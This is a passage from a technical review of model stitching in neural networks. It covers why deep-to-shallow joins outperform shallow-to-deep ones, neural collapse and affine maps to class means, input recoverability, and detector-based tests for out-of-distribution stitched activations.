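| **From sender block 4** | 10 blocks, enlarge 2× | 8 blocks, same size | 6 blocks, shrink 2× |
| **From sender block 6** | 12 blocks, enlarge 4× | 10 blocks, enlarge 2× | 8 blocks, same size |

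On this reading, the asymmetry arises because shallow-to-deep joins skip part of the processing that a classifier needs, and an affine stitch can't supply it, whereas deep-to-shallow joins only repeat some of the processing.

The count's agreement with the observed edge is not independent evidence for this explanation, because $D \ge 1$ is the same inequality written another way. Support has to come from other predictions, such as that accuracy should fall gradually above the diagonal. In the eight-block example, a join one step above the diagonal still runs seven blocks, while one in the far corner runs only one. Small shortfalls may barely reduce accuracy. When Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith deleted single blocks from the middle stage of large ResNets with block structure, test accuracy barely changed.

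The ResNet-34 result adds the constraint that depth must be counted as a fraction of each network's blocks. Suppose block 6 of ResNet-34 feeds into ResNet-18 after block 4. The stitched network runs 6 + 4 = 10 blocks, more than the eight in the full ResNet-18. But $D$ is only 6/16 + 4/8, or 0.875, so the join falls below the edge that Hernandez and colleagues describe. If the edge follows relative depth, the first six blocks of ResNet-34 do about as much of the task as the first three of ResNet-18. The deeper network would then be spreading similar work over more blocks, much as Csordás, Manning and Potts concluded for two language models of different sizes.

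Running enough layers doesn't guarantee success. The bottom-left control cells have a $D$ of nearly 2 but scored badly because half of those layers were untrained. Trained networks can fail too. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) stitched world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. Each model's predictor has six layers. The study always cut both models at the same depth, so $D$ was exactly 1.

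The results still varied widely. In a simulated navigation task called Wall, a planner that relied on one stitched pair succeeded 30% of the time when the cut came after layer 1 and 62% when it came after layer 3. Across the six pairs cut after layer 3, success ranged from 0% to 64%. In both pairs near zero, the sender was the weakest of the three models. Li and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to that weakness, combined with errors that build up as the planner predicts several steps ahead. Classifying a small image in one pass tolerates more error, but these results still make it unlikely that a count of layers could predict stitching accuracy in general.

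The number of layers also doesn't explain why the repeated processing is harmless. In the 12-block join, the receiver's third block gets the output of six blocks of another network, although in training it only received the output of two. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that the stitch may only have to pass on class information, or that it may find unrealistic activations that happen to produce the right answers. They then tested the second explanation.

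### Whether resizing causes the asymmetry

Hernandez and colleagues also noticed that enlarging feature maps by copying values loses no information, while shrinking them with a strided convolution loses some. This matches the results, where the joins that work are the ones that enlarge the feature maps.

In a ResNet, this explanation is hard to separate from the effect of block count. In the table above, every join below the diagonal runs more than eight blocks and enlarges the feature maps, while every join above it runs fewer than eight and shrinks them. A low score at the top right could come from the missing blocks, the information lost in shrinking, or both.

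Shrinking may not be the main cause. The receiver classifies well from its own activation at the later layer, which has the same reduced size, so the smaller array can hold what the task requires. But the receiver reaches that size through several nonlinear layers, which can compute what to keep, while a strided convolution must select it in a single linear step. The stitch may lack the computation that normally happens before the shrinking, which would again point to missing layers as the cause.

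The flexibility of the stitch can't explain the asymmetry either. Shrinking stitches have many more weights than enlarging ones, yet shallow-to-deep joins did worse.

Lossless copying can explain only a limited amount in any case. The stitch preserves what the deep layer still holds, but it can't restore what the sender has already discarded. Within one network, each layer computes its activation from the layer before, so a deep layer can't hold more information about the image than a shallow one. Deep-to-shallow joins could therefore have an information advantage only if the shrinking step discarded more than the sender's extra layers did.

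A cleaner test would use networks whose layers all have the same shape, such as standard 12-block vision transformers, so that the stitch never resizes anything. Feeding the output of block 10 in one network into block 3 of the other gives a stitched network of 20 blocks, while feeding the output of block 2 into block 11 gives one of four. The two stitched networks should do about equally well if resizing caused the asymmetry, but the four-block network should still do much worse if missing layers caused it.

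The ResNet experiments allow a smaller version of this test. Blocks 8 to 13 of ResNet-34, its third stage, output the same shape as blocks 5 and 6 of ResNet-18, so joins between them need no resizing. Running ResNet-18 through block 5 and then ResNet-34 from block 14 uses 5/8 + 3/16 of a network, or about 0.81. Running ResNet-34 through block 13 and then ResNet-18 from block 6 uses 13/16 + 3/8, or about 1.19.

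If the effect depends on resizing, the edge of the high region in the ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 grids should form a staircase that follows the stages, and both of these cells should be high. If it depends on depth, the edge should cut through the middle of the stage. Hernandez and colleagues describe a straight diagonal from corner to corner, which supports the depth explanation. But the shortfalls inside a single stage are small, and a general description of a heatmap is weak evidence about a few cells near the edge of the high region.

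Balogh and Jelasity later stitched ResNet-18s using bilinear interpolation in both directions, instead of copying and strided convolutions, and again found high accuracy between distant layers. The success of deep-to-shallow joins therefore doesn't depend on one way of enlarging feature maps. They also stitched ViT-Ti, a small vision transformer whose layers can be stitched without resizing. When they trained the stitch on task loss, another layer of the network often scored higher than the matching layer. So layers of unequal depth can join well without resizing. The count of wrong matches combines errors in both directions, so it can't be used to tell whether the directions still differ in such a network.

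### Very low layers into very high ones

The hardest joins in the Hernandez grids run from the start of one network to the end of another. Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, tried to make such joins work. Stitching could let engineers build new networks from existing ones without retraining them, so Traft wanted to find the limits on which parts fit together.

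Traft changed the usual method in three ways:

- The stitched network interpolates between feature maps of different height and width.
- The connector, which Traft calls an adapter, includes nonlinear steps, so it can compute things that no affine map can.
- Some adapters have a bottleneck, meaning that they squeeze the activation into fewer channels and expand it again afterwards, which saves computation.

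With these changes, Traft joined the lower layers of a ResNet-50 to the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer that processes an image in local windows. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the stitched network came close to the accuracy of the two original models. ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10, and the two halves come from different families of architecture.

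The difference in connectors can explain why shallow-to-deep stitching worked here despite the triangle. An affine stitch can only mix and rescale what the sender has already computed, whereas a nonlinear adapter is a small network that can learn, when trained on the task, some of the processing that the skipped layers would have done. In the eight-block example, the join from block 2 to block 6 leaves the network four blocks short. Each ResNet-18 block contains two convolutional layers, so a two-layer nonlinear adapter would make up for roughly one missing block, and a larger adapter could make up for more.

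Traft's success is therefore compatible with the idea that shallow-to-deep joins fail for lack of processing. It also shows that the ResNet-50's lower layers keep enough information for accurate classification on ImageNet, as expected of layers close to the pixels. It is much weaker evidence that those layers resemble the late layers of Swin-Tiny, because an adapter that can compute more can join layers that differ more.

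Athanasiadis and colleagues give a condition for using stitching to measure similarity. The connector has to be flexible enough for non-trivial mappings, but the stitched network's capacity should not exceed that of its two partial networks combined. This condition is hardest to meet when a shallow layer is joined to a much deeper one. The two partial networks together are then much smaller than one full network, so an adapter that makes up for the missing layers adds the capacity that the condition excludes.

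One possible control is to train the same adapter on the lower layers of an untrained ResNet-50, which could show how much of the accuracy comes from the adapter. If accuracy stayed close to that of the original models, the adapter and the Swin-Tiny layers, rather than the trained lower layers, would account for nearly all of it. This is a real risk for early cuts, since Hernandez and colleagues found high scores with untrained senders even when the stitch was a plain convolution.

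None of this matters much to an engineer who only wants an accurate hybrid. For that purpose, a connector that does some of the classifying is useful, and a wide gap in depth is a drawback to weigh against the layers saved. But Balogh and Jelasity warn that when engineers successfully combine networks by stitching, similar representations need not be the reason.

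## How much a deep layer must carry to drive a shallow one

Hernandez and colleagues considered two views of what a shallow receiver layer gets from a deep sender layer. The first is that the deep layer still holds most of what the image showed, so the stitch can give the receiver's early layers something close to their normal input. The second is that the deep layer holds little more than the image's class, which is enough for a high score because the stitched network only has to name the class. If the second view is right, a high score is weak evidence that the two layers are alike.

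### What later layers cannot add

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. Let $Y$ be an image's label, $X$ the image and $H_i$ the activation at layer $i$. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so for a later layer $k > i$ these quantities form a chain:

$$Y \to X \to H_i \to H_k$$

The data-processing inequality states that processing an activation cannot add information about the image or its label:

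$$I(X;H_k) \le I(X;H_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;H_k) \le I(Y;H_i)$$

$H_k$ depends on $X$ only through $H_i$, so it adds no information about $X$ once $H_i$ is known. Together, the two therefore carry exactly as much information about $X$ as $H_i$ alone. They must also carry at least as much as $H_k$ alone, so $H_i$ carries at least as much as $H_k$. In a ResNet, this inequality holds for cuts between blocks, but a cut inside a block would miss whatever the shortcut carries.

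So a shallow sender layer holds at least as much information about the label as the sender's last layer, which the sender uses to classify images accurately. Missing information in the sender therefore cannot explain why shallow-to-deep stitches fail. The stitch could still discard some of this information, since it is another processing step and the same inequality applies: $I(Y;T(H_i)) \le I(Y;H_i)$.

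Mutual information does not measure how hard the information is to extract. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) distinguishes it from the information that a restricted decoder, such as a linear map, can use. Usable information can grow with depth, and the paper cites work by Alain and Bengio in which linear classifiers separated the classes better at deeper layers. An early layer may hold everything needed to recognise a cat, but in a form that an affine stitch and the receiver's last few layers cannot decode.

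### When activations gather by class

The class reading has a precise extreme case. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on their training images. In the last layer before the class scores, the activations of each class drew together around a single point, the class mean. The researchers named this pattern neural collapse. One common measure of it compares the spread within classes to the spread between them:

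$$\frac{\text{average of } \|h - \mu_{y}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|\mu_{c} - \mu\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is an image's activation, $\mu_y$ is the mean activation for its class, $\mu_c$ is the mean for class $c$, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the class means. The ratio is zero under full collapse.

The class means also spread out evenly. Measured from their common centre, they approach equal lengths and equal angles. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means approaches $-1/(K-1)$, which for ten classes is an angle of about 96 degrees. $K$ points arranged like this form a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or a tetrahedron, and span $K-1$ dimensions.

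### Sending each class to a chosen point

If a sender layer has fully collapsed, an affine stitch that is allowed to use the whole activation can drive any layer of a receiver. The class means need only be affinely independent, which means that the differences between one mean and each of the others are linearly independent. For example, three points are affinely independent if they don't lie on a line. The corners of a simplex are always affinely independent.

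Let $m_1,\dots,m_K$ be affinely independent class means in the sender, and let $t_1,\dots,t_K$ be any points in the receiver's activation space. We want a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ with $Wm_k + b = t_k$ for every class $k$.

1. Put the differences $m_k - m_K$, for $k = 1,\dots,K-1$, into the columns of a matrix $D$. Put the differences $t_k - t_K$ into the columns of $E$.
2. The columns of $D$ are linearly independent, so $D^{\top}D$ has an inverse and $D^{\dagger} = (D^{\top}D)^{-1}D^{\top}$ satisfies $D^{\dagger}D = I$.
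3. Set $W = ED^{\dagger}$ and $b = t_K - Wm_K$. Then $WD = E$, which means that $W(m_k - m_K) = t_k - t_K$ for every $k < K$.
4. Therefore $Wm_k + b = W(m_k - m_K) + t_K = t_k$. For $k = K$, the definition of $b$ gives the result directly.

Here is an example with three classes. The sender's means are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, and the targets are $(2,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The third mean is the origin, so $b$ must equal the third target. $D$ is the identity matrix, so $W = E$, whose columns are $(2,0)-(-1,-1) = (3,1)$ and $(0,3)-(-1,-1) = (1,4)$:

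$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first mean goes to $(3,1) + (-1,-1) = (2,0)$, the second to $(1,4) + (-1,-1) = (0,3)$ and the third to $(-1,-1)$, as required.

Suppose each class's target is an activation that the receiver itself produced for a correctly classified image of that class. The stitched network then maps every cat image to the receiver's activation for the same cat image, and the receiver outputs "cat". The network would classify every image correctly while carrying no information about the image beyond its class.

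The argument applies to any receiver layer, from the first to the last, even if the two networks process images differently. But the receiver must be able to produce every class. An untrained receiver may assign almost every input to the same class, in which case suitable targets don't exist. This is consistent with the low scores that Hernandez and colleagues found with untrained receivers.

### Where the proof stops

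Real activations are spread around their class means. If an activation is $m_k + e$, the stitch sends it to $t_k + We$, so the receiver has to correctly classify a cloud of points around the target. In the example, $W$ stretches $e$ by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6, depending on the direction of $e$. The stretching is much worse if two class means are close together and their targets are far apart.

Most measurements of collapse use training images, while researchers normally score stitched networks on test images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 until the training activations had nearly collapsed, but the test activations remained clearly spread out. Larger training sets reduced this spread without making it negligible.

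Collapse also varies with depth. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured it throughout a ResNet-18, a VGG11 (a convolutional network without shortcuts) and a simple six-layer network. The spread within classes fell steadily over the early layers and then levelled off, while the class means kept moving apart to the end. On easy tasks such as digit recognition, assigning each activation to the nearest class mean reproduced the whole network's answers well before the last layer. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, this happened only in the final layers, and training did not clearly reduce the spread within classes. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, a 2026 theory paper, links the layer-by-layer decrease in spread to the ratio of a network's depth to its width.

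Collapse cannot explain the whole triangle of high scores. An affine map could send fully collapsed activations to any receiver layer, including later ones, so every join from such a sender layer should succeed. But a middle layer of a small ResNet stitches well only into receiver layers at or before its own relative depth. Its activations cannot have collapsed completely, and the receiver's remaining layers must still help separate the classes. The proof applies best to joins from the sender's last blocks. It also suggests a test on digits, where the classes separate early. Middle layers there should stitch well into later layers too, so the region of high scores should extend above the diagonal.

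The other gap is that a 1×1 convolution, with its single $W$ and $b$ for all grid positions, is weaker than the map in the proof. It has to satisfy

$$Wm_{k,p} + b = t_{k,p}$$

for every class $k$ and every position $p$ at once, where $m_{k,p}$ holds only the channel values at that position. Suppose the sender has 512 channels on a 4×4 grid and there are ten classes. That makes 160 mean vectors. As many as 513 points can be affinely independent in 512 dimensions, so an exact solution may exist, but means at neighbouring positions may be so alike that separating them takes a very large $W$. Enlarging by copying adds another restriction: every target must consist of uniform tiles, and an early layer's normal activation, which responds to edges and textures, rarely does.

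The stitch may therefore be unable to produce a suitable target. It can still succeed if the receiver also correctly classifies activations that the receiver would never produce itself.

### Stitching noise into a trained classifier

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the extreme case by replacing the sender with random numbers. For each class, they drew one random array in the shape that the receiver expected at the cut. At one position in a ResNet-18, this array had 64 channels of 7×7 values, or 3,136 numbers. They made 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples per class by adding fresh random noise to that class's array, then trained only the stitch, a 1×1 convolution with a normalisation step on each side.

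These inputs carry only a class, with no image behind them, so the stitch cannot pass on any visual detail. The clusters are also well separated. Two random arrays of this size lie about 23 units apart, while noise at the usual setting of 0.1 typically moves a point only about 0.1 units along the line between them.

When the noise was stitched into a ResNet-18 trained to read digits on coloured backgrounds, the network classified it at least as accurately as its own images. The affine proof can't fully explain this. At the cut described above, ten classes and 49 positions give 490 mean vectors, but in 64 channels no more than 65 points can be affinely independent. The stitch could not have mapped all 490 to freely chosen values, so the receiver must have worked with inputs that only roughly suited it.

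Smith and colleagues then repeated the test with a larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its own accuracy on photographs is 76.1%.

| Where the noise enters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 4.8% |
| Before block 2 | 4.1% |
| Before block 3 | 96.6% |
| Before block 4 | 100% |
| Before block 5 | 100% |
| Before the final classifier | 100% |

Scores above 76.1% don't mean that noise improves the network, because telling these clusters apart is much easier than recognising photographs. The failures at the first two cuts are more informative. Using a single map at every position is a severe restriction with 1,000 classes, a large grid and few channels. Training may also have been too short, since Smith and colleagues ran 20 epochs without tuning and thought longer runs might succeed. Fewer clusters were easier, and with only two, the stitch into an ImageNet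 network reached 100% within one epoch.

Smith and colleagues also widened the clusters. At one cut in a ResNet-18 trained on plain digits, raising the noise from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 96.0%. In VGG19, which has no shortcuts, some receivers gave very uneven results, and accuracy in the worst case ranged from 40% to 80% across repeated runs. They suggest that the larger grid at that cut, 32×32 instead of 7×7, may be one reason.

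A related experiment shows that the stitch can rearrange the classes. Smith and colleagues cut a digit classifier, stitched it back to itself at the same layer, and trained the stitch on labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked well at later layers and less well at early ones. The stitch moved each class to the place where the receiver represents the next one, as the affine proof allows. If it had only passed on the details of the 7, the receiver would have classified the picture as a 7.

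These experiments show that class information can be enough for a ten-class receiver, but not that real deep layers contain nothing else. None of them joined a real sender to a receiver layer at a different depth. A deep-to-shallow join with shifted labels would be a useful next test. If shifting the labels did not reduce accuracy, the stitch would not depend on passing the receiver a recognisable version of the image.

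### How much of the image survives

Hernandez and colleagues turned activations back into images to see what detail survived. They took activations from the first convolution and from points up to five blocks into a network, and stitched each into the receiver's first layer, so that the stitch's output was an image. Compared with the original photographs, the generated images showed no clear pattern except that fine detail faded with depth.

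This fits the usual view that layers gradually discard detail, but the stitch could produce the same effect. If the stitch enlarges an 8×8 activation by copying, a 32×32 picture can contain at most 64 differently coloured squares, so it will look coarse no matter how much detail the channels hold.

A stronger method searches for an image that would produce a given activation. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, did this with 64 ImageNet photographs and several vision models. They added noise to each activation, then adjusted a candidate image over 10,000 steps until its activation matched the noisy one. They measured the most noise they could add and still recover the photograph almost exactly, on a scale from 0 (no noise) to 1 (a noisy activation uncorrelated with the original). In VGG19, this averaged 0.81 at the first convolutional layer, 0.73 at the fifth and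 0.11 at the thirteenth.

So a good deal of detail survives to the middle of the network, but what remains by the late layers is fragile. A stitch may get little use even from that, because it has to extract the detail with one affine map instead of a 10,000-step search.

Spiridonov and colleagues used a linear decoder, which is closer to a stitch, to measure how much of the variation in each convolutional layer's input they could reconstruct from its output. In seven of nine ImageNet networks, counting only convolutions wider than 1×1, this share fell from nearly all at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last. These figures are lower bounds, because stronger decoders recovered more. For a ResNet, the figures also leave out what the shortcut carries.

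The share of variation the decoder recovered depended heavily on the number of classes. In the last layer of a ResNet-18, it recovered 93% after training on CIFAR-10 but only 49% after training on CIFAR-100. A layer with random weights showed nearly the same difference when given the same inputs, so the difference comes from the inputs. With ten classes, the late activations are probably already simple when they reach the layer, leaving little to lose. A high percentage here is therefore not evidence that the layer holds much of the original image.

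Hui and colleagues describe a case that would separate the two readings more cleanly, in which a network learns only to tell animals from objects and its activations collapse completely to two points. Five of the ten original classes would share each point, so no classifier working from those points could score above 20% on the ten classes. Stitching such a sender into a ten-class receiver would show how much detail the sender still supplies beyond its own two classes.

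For small image classifiers, the evidence suggests that middle layers keep plenty of detail, while the last layers mostly supply the class in usable form. The class is enough to explain the most extreme deep-to-shallow joins.

### Tasks without a few classes

Language models are a much harder case for the class reading. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, for almost all parameter values, a transformer language model gives different prompts different activations. They found no two prompts with the same activations in billions of comparisons on six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations. In terms of the data-processing inequality, no layer loses any information about the prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies recovery from the last layer's activations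 alone, where there is still only one right answer but it is difficult to find efficiently.

This supports the detail reading only weakly, because two activations count as different even if they differ by a millionth, and an affine stitch might be unable to use such a difference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to a model's output probabilities, so in principle the final prediction also identifies the prompt. When Onoo and colleagues disturbed the activations of language models, they could still recover the text almost perfectly from the lower layers of some models, but not from GPT-2.

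The affine argument is much weaker for language models because they have too many possible answers. GPT-2 chooses its next token from 50,257 possibilities, and each activation in its smallest version has 768 numbers. At most 769 points can be affinely independent in that space, so a stitch cannot send every possible next token to an arbitrary target. The model's score also depends on the probabilities it gives to many tokens, so passing on only its best guess would not preserve its performance. If a deep-to-shallow stitch between language models preserved next-token prediction, neural collapse would be a poor explanation. But if researchers scored the same stitch only on multiple-choice questions with four options, four well-separated clusters could again be enough.

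## Whether the stitch feeds the receiver unfamiliar activations

The "hacking" hypothesis of Hernandez and colleagues is that the stitch outputs out-of-distribution activations, unlike any the receiver produces from normal images, and that the receiver's remaining layers still classify them correctly. The stitch might, for example, produce a generic, unrealistic mix of the features that matter most for a class.

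The hypothesis is that the stitch outputs activations that are unusual for the receiver, and that the stitched network succeeds because they are unusual. If the first claim is true, the outputs should lie much further from the receiver's normal activations than the outputs of a stitch trained to imitate those activations, and a good detector should be able to distinguish them from normal activations. If the second is also true, forcing the outputs to be normal should reduce accuracy. The published tests mostly address the first claim.

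### Comparing distances

For each image, Hernandez and colleagues compared three activations at the join:

- $E$, the receiver's own activation
- $V$, the output of a stitch trained on the task
- $S$, the output of a stitch trained by direct matching to reproduce $E$

They computed the mean squared error between each pair over all of CIFAR-10 and all pairs of layers in their small ResNets. The error between $E$ and $S$ is the baseline for a small error. If the task-trained stitch were hacking the receiver, they expected the error between $E$ and $V$ to be many orders of magnitude larger than this baseline.

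Their results come in four sets, possibly one for each combination of trained and untrained networks. The average errors were:

| | $E$ and $V$ | $E$ and $S$ | $S$ and $V$ | First error divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 2.8 |
| Set 2 | 260,000 | 110,000 | 63,000 | 2.4 |
| Set 3 | 2.2 | 0.0021 | 2.2 | about 1,000 |
| Set 4 | 73,000 | 42,000 | 21,000 | 1.7 |

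The task-trained stitch was further from the receiver's activation in every set, but the gap was the expected size only in set 3. Hernandez and colleagues therefore said they could not conclude that the stitch was probably hacking the receiver. In set 1, the averages for joins between layers at the same position were 0.044 and 0.015, almost the same as for all joins, so the extra error there isn't specific to joins across depths.

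The three errors are also linked. The difference between $E$ and the best imitation is uncorrelated with every affine function of the sender's activations, so for a perfectly fitted imitating stitch

$$\mathbb{E}\|E-V\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|E-S\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|S-V\|^2$$

The first term on the right is the unavoidable error, which no affine stitch of the same form could remove, and the second is the extra distance that comes from training on the task rather than on imitation. The measured averages add up only roughly, as expected for stitches trained by gradient descent. In set 1, the extra distance (0.020) is about as large as the unavoidable error (0.016), a noticeable but moderate departure from imitation.

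Even a huge gap would have been hard to interpret, because an activation can be far from the right one and still be normal. Suppose a receiver's normal activations all have the form $(t, 0)$, with $t$ between −10 and 10. If the normal activation for an image is $(-5, 0)$, an output of $(5, 0)$ has a mean squared error of 50 but is a normal activation for some other image. An output of $(-5, 1)$ has an error of only 0.5, but the receiver never produces it.

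Distance from the receiver's activations was also a poor guide to accuracy. The imitating stitches came closer, but Hernandez and colleagues could not get high accuracy from them, even with thirty epochs of training instead of four. They suggested that only a few directions in the activation matter for the task, and that a stitch trained without labels can't favour those directions.

### A detector for each layer

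Balogh and Jelasity tested directly whether stitched activations look unusual. They adapted an existing method for detecting unusual images so that it worked on activations. For a receiver $g$ and a layer $j$, the procedure was:

1. Run images through the receiver, record the activations at layer $j$, and give each activation its image's label.
2. Train a new network, the detector, to classify these activations for 100 epochs. For ResNets, the detector was a whole ResNet-18 that first resized the activation to 32×32. Detectors with only as many layers as the rest of the receiver classified well, but they were poor at spotting unusual activations from deeper layers.
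3. Train the detector for another 20 epochs on equal numbers of normal and unusual activations. The normal ones came from CIFAR-5M, a set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, and the unusual ones from a collection of 300,000 random images.
4. Run the detector on the stitch's outputs and on the receiver's own activations, and measure how well its scores separate the two.

The score is called the energy. If the detector's class scores for an activation $a$ are $z_1(a),\dots,z_C(a)$, the energy is

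$$\mathcal{E}(a) = -\log\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{z_c(a)}$$

One large class score makes the energy low. With ten classes, a single score of 25 and nine scores of 0 give an energy of about −25, while ten scores of 0 give about −2.3. The second round of training kept the classification loss and added a penalty, with a weight of 0.1:

$$\max\big(0,\ \mathcal{E}(a_{\text{in}})+25\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\ -7-\mathcal{E}(a_{\text{out}})\big)^2$$

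The penalty pushes the energy of normal activations $a_{\text{in}}$ below −25 and that of random-image activations $a_{\text{out}}$ above −7. The detector never trains on a stitch's output.

Balogh and Jelasity summarised how well energy separates stitched from normal activations with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has a higher energy than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 means that the energies don't distinguish the two groups, and 1 means that every stitched activation has a higher energy than every normal one.

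### What the detectors found

The main results come from self-stitching a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives the relative accuracy of a task-trained join, followed by its AUROC.

| | Into layer 1 | Into layer 4 | Into layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From layer 1** | 1.00, AUROC 0.55 | 0.86, AUROC 1.00 | 0.40, AUROC 0.98 |
| **From layer 2** | 1.00, AUROC 0.53 | 0.94, AUROC 0.97 | 0.45, AUROC 0.97 |
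| **From layer 3** | 0.99, AUROC 1.00 | 0.99, AUROC 0.64 | 0.63, AUROC 0.96 |
| **From layer 5** | 0.97, AUROC 1.00 | 0.99, AUROC 0.51 | 0.88, AUROC 0.90 |
| **From layer 8** | 1.00, AUROC 1.00 | 1.00, AUROC 1.00 | 1.00, AUROC 0.70 |

The most extreme deep-to-shallow join, from layer 8 into layer 1, kept all of the network's accuracy, and the detector completely separated its activations from normal ones. This is strong evidence for the hypothesis's claim about what the stitch outputs. But some deep-to-shallow joins between nearby layers worked without unusual activations. For example, the join from layer 5 into layer 4 kept 99% of the accuracy, and the detector's AUROC was 0.51, close to chance.

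Results for stitches into layer 1 change abruptly between sender layers 2 and 3, where the stitch also first has to enlarge the feature maps. To check whether resizing was responsible, Balogh and Jelasity built a ResNet whose feature maps keep the same height and width throughout. Task-trained stitches between its distant layers still reached high accuracy while feeding the receiver out-of-distribution activations.

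The most surprising results came from stitching a layer to itself. Each stitch started from the direct-matching solution, which in this case is the identity map. After 30 epochs of task-loss training, the AUROC was 0.89 at layer 6 and 0.70 at layer 8, although relative accuracy was 1.00 at both. Task-loss training can therefore move a stitch away from the identity without reducing accuracy.

At layer 7 the AUROC was 0.29, and for the join from layer 8 into layer 7 it was 0.10. Balogh and Jelasity treat values near 0.5 as normal. Values this far below 0.5 also show a clear difference, because they mean the stitched activations usually had lower energy than the real ones. Low energy goes with large class scores, so these activations may be more clearly sorted by class than normal ones. Task-loss training could produce this, because the loss keeps falling as the network's confidence in correct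 answers rises.

In ViT-Ti, where stitches never resize anything, training stitches on the task loss often produced out-of-distribution activations, even between layers at the same position. This happened both within one network and between two networks.

In both architectures, when directly matched stitches produced outputs that the detector flagged as out-of-distribution, accuracy was generally low. With task-loss training, by contrast, many successful stitches produced out-of-distribution outputs.

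### Why separation doesn't show cause

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that out-of-distribution activations cause task-loss training to give misleading similarity scores, which often fail to identify the matching layer. Their experiments show that these activations occur, but it is much less clear that the stitched networks need them.

A detector can respond to differences that have no effect on the receiver. Suppose the receiver's next layer uses only the sum of two numbers, and its normal activations have the form $(a, a)$. A stitch that outputs $(a+3, a-3)$ gives the same sum, so the receiver's later computations don't change. But a detector that uses the difference between the two numbers would separate stitched activations from normal ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

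Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a general definition of such differences. They study experiments that alter a network's activations to find out what those activations encode, not stitching, but the same problem arises. If $\psi$ is the rest of the network and $X$ is a set of activations, the behavioural null-space is

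$$\mathcal{N}(\psi,X) = \{v : \psi(x+v)=\psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}$$

Adding a vector from this set to any activation in $X$ leaves the output unchanged. Grant and colleagues call such differences harmless to claims about the overall computation, but not to claims about its intermediate steps. If the unusual part of a stitch's output lies in the receiver's behavioural null-space, removing it would not reduce accuracy.

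The AUROC also measures how consistently two sets of energies differ, not how large the difference is. If normal activations had energies between −26 and −25 and stitched ones between −24 and −23, the AUROC would be 1, even though both groups would be far from the −7 that marks activations from random images.

The ResNet-18 grid gives another reason to doubt the hypothesis. Unusual activations were about equally common in both directions, with an AUROC of at least 0.90 in 18 of the 28 deep-to-shallow joins and 19 of the 28 shallow-to-deep joins. But every deep-to-shallow join kept at least 97% of the accuracy, while shallow-to-deep joins kept as little as 40%. The presence of unusual activations can't explain that difference. The hypothesis could still be right, since a stitch may be able to exploit the receiver only when the sender supplies class information in an easily usable form.

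When a layer is joined to itself, the identity map gives full accuracy without unusual activations, so the drift at layers 6 and 8 was a by-product of training and not the reason for success. The same could be true of distant deep-to-shallow joins, but no stitch with normal activations is known to work for them. Direct matching does badly on many of these joins, which is some evidence that the unusual activations are needed. However, direct matching minimises average error, which can produce abnormal, blurred outputs, so its failure doesn't show that every stitch with normal outputs would fail.

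Normal-looking outputs would not show that the layers are similar, either. The detector doesn't take into account which image went into the sender, so a stitch that passes on only the class, like the ideal one in the class-means proof, could still look normal. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) makes the related point that a successful stitch only has to produce a small set of activations sufficient for the right behaviour, and can leave out the natural variation in the receiver's activations.

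### Interventions that would show cause

A direct test would be to replace each stitch output with a similar activation that is normal for the receiver, then run the rest of the receiver. If accuracy stayed high, the unusual part of the stitch output would be irrelevant. If accuracy collapsed, the stitch's success probably depended on that part.

Grant and colleagues illustrate this test with a small artificial network that has three hidden units. It takes four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and answers "class A" if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. The third unit computes $\max(0,\ h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$, which is zero for every normal activation of either class:

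- class A: $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$
- class B: $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$

Grant and colleagues add the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the first class B activation. The result, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, makes the network output "class A", but only because it switches on the third unit. The correct output for class A now comes from a pathway that no normal activation uses. Under the hacking hypothesis, the same may happen inside a receiver. When they move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of normal class A activations, the third unit switches off and the network no longer outputs "class A".

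The example also shows how this test can mislead, because a poor replacement can change the answer even when no hidden pathway was involved. The nearest mixture is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, halfway between the two normal class A activations, but the network doesn't assign that point to class A. The altered version of the second class B activation moves to the same point. Before the move, the network assigned it to class A through the first unit, which normal class A activations also use.

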